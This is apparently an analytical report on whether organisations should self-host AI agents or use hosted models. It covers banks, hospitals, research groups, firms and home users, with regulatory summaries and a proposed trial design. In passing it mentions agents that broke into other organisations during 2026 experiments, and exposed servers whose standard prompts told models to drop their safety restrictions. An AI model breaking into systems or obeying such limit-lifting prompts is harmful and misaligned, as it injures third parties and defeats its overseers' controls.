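The benefits of self-hosting depend on staff doing several jobs regularly. OpenAI ran its whole test environment itself in July 2026, but its staff still missed or misread several warnings. The table lists the work each benefit requires and how much of it a customer using a hosted model must also do.

| Benefit | Work it requires | What happens without the work | Does a hosted customer need to do it? |
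|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changes only when the deployer changes it | Recording the versions of the weights, template, engine, settings and tools | A script fetches a different file and nobody notices | Partly; it records the model name, prompts, settings and tools |
| Updates don't make the agent worse | Keeping a regression suite current and running it before each change | The deployer installs updates blindly, or stops installing them | Yes |
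| Staff find faults sooner | Reading traces regularly | The extra records fill a disk | Yes |
| Isolation limits the damage | Testing the network boundary, including what each permitted service can reach | The agent has a connection nobody knows about | Yes, for the sandbox around its tools |
| The server stays secure while the model stays fixed | Reading security warnings and patching the engine, drivers and operating system | Known holes stay open | Only for its own machines; the provider patches the model server |
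| The deployer can repair the server without waiting for a provider | Keeping someone on call who knows the engine | A fault on Friday evening lasts until Monday | Only for the agent; the provider repairs the model server |

A company that already tests its hosted agent, reads its traces and checks its sandbox does much of the work that self-hosting requires. If it self-hosted, it would also have to maintain the server and keep a fuller record of versions. A company that does none of this testing or checking would probably have fewer accidents with a hosted model, because the provider would at least maintain the server.

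### How many organisations self-host

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of organisations that self-host an open-weight model rather than rent access to one. About 61 percent of the 200 inference engines that Pape and colleagues counted are self-hosted libraries, but this doesn't give the share of organisations, because one program may have thousands of times as many users as another. Internet scans count only the servers that outsiders can reach, so they miss companies that keep their servers behind a firewall.

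A survey would also need careful wording to identify self-hosting. A company can self-host by renting a graphics processor from a cloud provider and administering the software itself, or it can buy a finished endpoint from the same provider. In both cases, its managers might say that they run an open model in the cloud.

### How many projects leave the version unpinned

There is better evidence on whether developers pin the model version. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, found unpinned versions in 72 of 200 open-source projects (36 percent). In a later, larger study, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues found them in 55 percent.

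The increase is weak evidence that developers became less careful. Half of the projects in the first study came from a GitHub search for software with more than 20 stars. Most of those in the second came from a search that accepted as few as three stars, so the second sample probably included more hobby projects. The researchers had also revised their detector. In a hand-checked sample from the second study, it flagged 97 cases and human checkers found 98, with 84 in common, so its false positives and missed cases nearly cancelled out.

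Neither study gives separate figures for hosted and local models, so they don't show whether self-hosters pin more often. The later search did include projects that mention Ollama or vLLM.

In the later study, 42 percent of projects also made calls without a limit on, for example, output length, waiting time or retries. These omissions are easy to fix, since a typical project with any of the bad habits had 12 flagged calls in four files. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending every call through one shared piece of code that accepts only pinned versions. Maintaining a regression suite takes far more work than that, which suggests that many of these projects don't have one either.

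### Defence and other air-gapped government bodies

There is little public evidence on how defence bodies run their agents or how often those agents cause accidents. HTX, Singapore's public-safety agency, runs its own processors, but Thoughtworks attributes this to the risk of losing access to computing. Six security agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks, but government departments may not follow that advice.

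The inequality S + D + C > E + U + M + W compares self-hosting with calling a hosted model over the internet, which an air-gapped body may not be able to do. If its rules forbid outside connections, it gives up no provider monitoring (M) and no stronger hosted model (W) by self-hosting. It should compare the agent with the people who would otherwise do the work. If a clerk searching an archive misses 3 percent of the relevant documents and the self-hosted agent misses 5 percent, the agent makes the search less reliable, even if every other model the body is allowed to use would do worse.

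For an organization that handles secret files, containment (C) is probably the largest term, since one leak could do more harm than years of ordinary mistakes. Such an organization also tends to have clean drives, transfer rules and guards already, so adding an agent costs it less than it would a company building an air gap from nothing. Unpatched software (U) matters less than it would on a connected server, though a malicious document can still exploit it.

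The body's own serving errors (E) are the main worry. An outside engineer who knows the serving engine can't log in and may not be allowed into the building. If the body employs such an engineer, it probably has a stronger case for self-hosting than any other kind of deployer.

### Banks

Banks have long validated their models, which means checking that a model works as intended before and during its use. US regulators issued guidance on credit-scoring models as early as 1997. Under the regulators' current rules, a bank benefits only slightly from freezing its agent's model.

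On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, explains the change. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and changing too fast. It is unenforceable, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it simplifies the validation of models bought from vendors, but this doesn't help with agents, which the guidance excludes.

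The OCC filled part of this gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). The title is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework doesn't create new duties for banks. It suggests that controls should depend on an agent's authority and the harm it could do, regardless of how sophisticated its model is. For example, a simple program that follows fixed rules but can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents (OCC, 2026).

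The OCC framework comes closest to offering a benefit for banks that freeze a model's weights in its part on model risk. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the scope and frequency of a bank's checks may depend on how fast the model changes and whether the bank relies on a continuously updated one. A bank with frozen weights could therefore argue that it needs full revalidation less often, but it would still have to persuade the examiner.

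Freezing the model does not obviously put an agent in a lower risk tier. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether someone can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. How often the model changes isn't among them. Steptoe adds that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even when the model stays the same. For example, if a bank lets its frozen support agent start waiving fees, the agent becomes riskier and needs a new assessment.

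A bank can also use contracts to seek some control over changes. Steptoe recommends considering whether contracts require vendors to give notice of material changes in what their AI does. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) recommends that the provider keep the bank's inventory of agents up to date, and that any expansion of an agent's access go through a formal change process. Its example is a customer-service agent that may answer questions and book appointments but may not waive fees or issue refunds.

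Both law firms sell this kind of advice, and contracts have limits. Notice of a change doesn't let the bank keep the old version, and a provider can't give notice of a server fault it hasn't detected. A small bank may also have too little bargaining power to get these terms. Still, contracts and a pinned version should reduce S, the losses that self-hosting would otherwise avoid through stability.

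It is less clear what banks do in practice. Three people told Reuters that US regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and can control increasingly autonomous systems (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The regulators also asked who approves agents' actions and how a bank would shut an agent down. A partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton said in the same report that banks often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place.

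Some deployers may not know where they use AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a bank claiming to use no AI could still have to show state examiners its software inventory and recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. Banks therefore have a reason to record software versions even if they never host a model.

The question about Chinese technology matters for W, the losses from using a weaker model, because several of the strongest open models, including the Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek families, come from Chinese companies. Regulators' questions about such models are not a ban, but a cautious bank may still avoid the models and have fewer good ones to choose from.

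A large bank with its own validation staff and server engineers could gain from self-hosting, mainly through better diagnosis (D) and through keeping customer data on its own machines. A community bank with a few technical staff faces much the same problem as any other small firm. According to a 2025 OCC bulletin, the regulator's guidance doesn't require community banks to validate their models every year, so a small bank's agent could run for a long time without anyone testing it properly.

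### Hospitals and medical devices

US rules on medical devices reward control over changes more clearly. AI in a medical device may need repeated adjustment, and the manufacturer may have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve each change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out an alternative. As the National Law Review explains, the manufacturer describes its planned changes when it applies to sell the device, and the FDA can authorise the device and those changes together.

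Suppose a device sorts X-ray reports by urgency. The plan might say that the manufacturer will retrain the model once a year and release the new version only if it misses no more urgent cases than the old one on a fixed set of reports. The manufacturer can then update the model without another application, but it has to know what will change, which is difficult if the device calls a hosted model behind an alias. Holding the weights is one way to know, and using a pinned hosted version might be another.

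That guidance covers AI-enabled devices generally. The FDA is still considering how to handle generative AI, and published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own, which would be harder with a provider that changes its servers without telling customers.

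Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and the logic that coordinates a device's steps among the things that can change its behaviour even when the weights are frozen. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would favour companies that collect and read good records, wherever their model runs.

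Another idea in the paper could make closed models easier to use by letting their developers voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about a model, in what the agency calls a master file. Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA the capsule's ingredients without revealing them to the company that fills it. The device's manufacturer wouldn't need to see that information, though the file alone wouldn't stop the provider from changing its servers.

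These rules mainly concern manufacturers. A hospital that buys a device depends on the manufacturer to control the device's version. A hospital agent that only books appointments is unlikely to count as a medical device. There is little public evidence on how many hospitals run their own models or how well they maintain them.

A hospital has a good reason to keep patient records on its own machines, so the privacy benefit of self-hosting may be large. But hospitals also run overnight, and an agent that fails at 3 a.m. can delay care. A hospital without engineers on call would probably do better to buy a device whose maker manages changes properly, and to limit the permissions of any other agent it uses.

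### Research groups

Research groups are the only deployers with anything like an adoption figure. Pape and colleagues searched more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found local use of open-weight models in about a quarter of them. Because the figure is a share of papers rather than of groups, a laboratory that publishes often is counted many times.

Researchers often have the clearest need for the extra control. Kaplan could not have measured changes in a model's activations through a provider's API. For researchers, W is often zero because they want to study the open model itself. They also have little need for a provider's monitoring if the experiment consists of test questions and has no connection to real customers.

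However, many groups don't record enough for readers to repeat their work, though the groups themselves may be able to. Some don't even name the inference engine they used.

For a research group, a serving error often shows up as a false finding. A group that ran one model with a reference library and another with Ollama's defaults could mistake a difference in settings for a difference between models. Running a few questions on a second engine before publication would catch many of these errors and costs much less than keeping staff on call.

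Groups that test agents on hacking or give them access to real tools also need a tested network boundary. For them, C depends more on someone checking every day what the agent can reach than on owning the server. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 were taking part in experiments run by companies with far more security staff than a university department has.

### Large firms with platform teams

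A large firm may have a platform team, a group of engineers who run shared computing services for the rest of the company. The team can spread the cost of self-hosting over many agents. The inequality leaves out the cost of prevention, but a simple threshold can include it:

N > F / b

Here *N* is the number of requests a year, *F* is the yearly cost of the extra staff time, and *b* is the average accident loss per request that self-hosting avoids, minus the losses it adds. This assumes the hardware costs about as much as the provider would charge. If *b* is zero or negative, no number of requests is enough to cover *F*.

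As a hypothetical example, suppose *b* is one cent and a team of six engineers costs $900,000 a year. Self-hosting then pays for itself above 90 million requests a year, which a firm could reach with 30 agents handling three million each. The true value of *b* is unknown, and most of the disagreement over self-hosting is about whether it is positive.

A team of six can also share night and weekend duty. Each engineer would be on call for eight or nine weeks a year, compared with 26 on a team of two. A two-person rota may work for a while, but it can't continue if either engineer resigns.

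Hugging Face quickly analyzed its attack logs with an open model, which suggests that a capable team can make D large. But expertise doesn't prevent serving errors, as Microsoft's outdated engine showed. Having someone on call isn't enough either. OpenAI had staff to answer the alert in June 2026, but they didn't know enough about what the agents were doing.

A mixture of self-hosted and commercial models, like the one Thoughtworks uses, may suit many large firms. The platform team can run narrow tasks on a self-hosted open model when it is good enough and send harder tasks to a commercial provider.

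### Small firms

The same threshold is hard for a small firm to meet. If the shop needs only a fifth of an engineer's time, which costs $30,000 a year, and *b* is again one cent, it needs three million requests a year for self-hosting to pay for itself. It has only 100,000, so self-hosting would have to avoid 30 cents of losses per request to justify the cost. In the earlier example, two bad provider updates caused about two cents of harm per request in total.

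A fifth of an engineer's time may also be too little. Even an engineer who works 40 hours a week is at their desk for only 24 percent of the week, so a fault that starts at a random time has about a 76 percent chance of starting while they're away. If the shop's agent starts making wrong edits at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, it will handle about 730 requests in between. An agent that stops completely does less damage, because customers can wait or call.

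A small firm can reduce this risk by turning the agent off outside working hours or by having the harness stop it after several failed checks. Either measure also works with a hosted model. The firm would then lack only the server repairs that a provider's night staff would have made.

Public evidence on small firms is poor. Tharippala's observation that companies often hand the work to existing staff comes from someone who sells security products, but it is plausible for a firm with one technical employee. The studies of unpinned versions cover open-source projects, many of which don't belong to a business.

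For most small firms, E and U are therefore likely to exceed any gain from stability. Such a firm would get most of the useful controls by running a pinned hosted model in its own harness. There are exceptions, such as a small medical practice that sorts scanned letters overnight on a machine with no network connection. Its task is narrow, so W may be close to zero, and someone checks the results in the morning.

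### Individuals running personal agents

A person who runs an agent at home has to do every job in the table alone. The largest body of relevant evidence comes from two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, which scanned the internet for servers running Ollama. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that over 293 days the companies found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that outsiders could reach. A little over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

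Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so a person or an installation script had changed a setting on these machines. Many were open only briefly. About 36 percent appeared in a single observation, while 13 percent, or roughly 23,000 servers, produced 76 percent of all sightings. That 23,000 is a better guide than the total to how many servers stay open for long periods.

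It is hard to tell how many of the exposed Ollama servers belong to individuals. One classification put 56 percent on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Another put 32 percent on telecom and residential networks and 32 percent with the largest cloud companies. Small firms also use ordinary broadband, and between 16 and 19 percent of the servers had no clear classification. The scans also didn't count servers that are properly closed, so they can't show what share of owners leave them exposed.

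More than 48 percent of the servers advertised tool calling, which SentinelOne considers the most serious risk. The models on these servers can write tool calls, but the harness normally carries them out, so a stranger who reaches only the model server doesn't automatically gain control of the owner's files or email. The stranger can still use the owner's electricity and graphics processor, and may exploit a flaw in the engine. The danger is much greater if the harness or a tool is also open to the internet.

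In the scans, the average number of models on each server rose from three in March to four by the end of the year. Servers on home and telecom networks had more models than others but were less often running one when scanned. This looks more like people trying out models than keeping an agent on one fixed version. SentinelOne also found at least 201 servers with standard prompts that told the model to drop its safety restrictions, counting only prompts visible from outside.

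Home hardware limits the choice of model. The most common model size was between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the model files used 4-bit compression. W is therefore likely to be large for an agent that plans trips or sorts out tax problems, and small for one that renames photographs.

An individual can gain privacy by self-hosting if the server stays closed to outsiders and the agent's tools don't send the data elsewhere. That might be enough reason to self-host an agent that reads a diary or medical letters. But someone who wants an agent to manage email and payments and doesn't plan to install updates would probably have fewer accidents with a hosted model that asks before each important action.

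### Whether hosting or care explains a good record

An organisation that keeps a regression suite and reads its traces may be more willing to run its own model, and it would have fewer accidents than others even with a provider. So if self-hosters turned out to have fewer accidents than hosted customers, that wouldn't show that self-hosting was the reason.

Suppose careful organisations have two accidents per 100,000 requests and careless ones have ten, wherever the model runs. If 80 percent of self-hosters are careful but only 30 percent of hosted customers are, self-hosters will average 3.6 accidents and hosted customers 7.6. Self-hosting would appear to halve the accident rate, even though the difference comes entirely from which organisations self-host.

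More generally, let A₁ be the number of accidents an organisation would have if it self-hosted, and A₀ the number it would have with a hosted model. The observed difference between the two groups is

average of (A₁ − A₀) among self-hosters + (average A₀ among self-hosters − average A₀ among hosted customers)

The first part is the effect of self-hosting on the deployers who chose it. The second part, in the second pair of brackets, is the difference in accidents between those deployers and the others that would exist even if nobody self-hosted. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is −4.

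Scans for open Ollama servers can be biased in the opposite direction, because they find only owners who left their servers open. These owners are probably less careful than the average self-hoster, so their poor record on updates is weak evidence about how a bank with a security team would handle them.

A randomised trial could separate the effect of self-hosting from the effect of the deployer's care. It would recruit organisations that want to self-host and already do the work in the table. Half, chosen at random, would move to their own servers this year, and the rest would stay on a pinned hosted model for a year before moving. Both halves would use the same kind of harness, permissions, tests and trace reading. Because all the organisations wanted to self-host and chance decided which moved first, the two halves should be about equally careful.

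The effect of self-hosting also needs to be separated from the effect of the model. A third group could rent an endpoint that serves the same open model the self-hosters use. Comparing this group with the self-hosters would show the effect of running the server, and comparing it with the closed-model group would mostly show the effect of changing the model and provider.

A clear answer would require studying more than one organisation. By the usual formula, detecting a fall in harmful mistakes from 1 percent to 0.8 percent takes about 35,000 requests in each group, which even the shop could supply within a year. But a server fault spoils many requests at once, so the requests aren't independent. If each organisation has about two serious faults a year, a group of ten would have only about 20. Chance alone could fairly easily give one group 15 and another 25.

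The lottery would also measure the effect of self-hosting only on organisations that want it and have prepared for it. A less expensive study could follow firms before and after they move to self-hosting, and compare them with firms that move later. But firms often rewrite their harness and tighten its permissions during the move, then attribute the results to the new server. The comparison firms, while still hosted, would therefore have to make the same improvements at the same time.

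No published study appears to have made either comparison. Both would also be poor measures of the risk of rare disasters, since a company learns very little from a year without one. The organisations could also count near misses, such as connections that the firewall blocked or deletions that a person refused to approve. These are more common, and a hosted customer's harness can record them just as a self-hoster's can.
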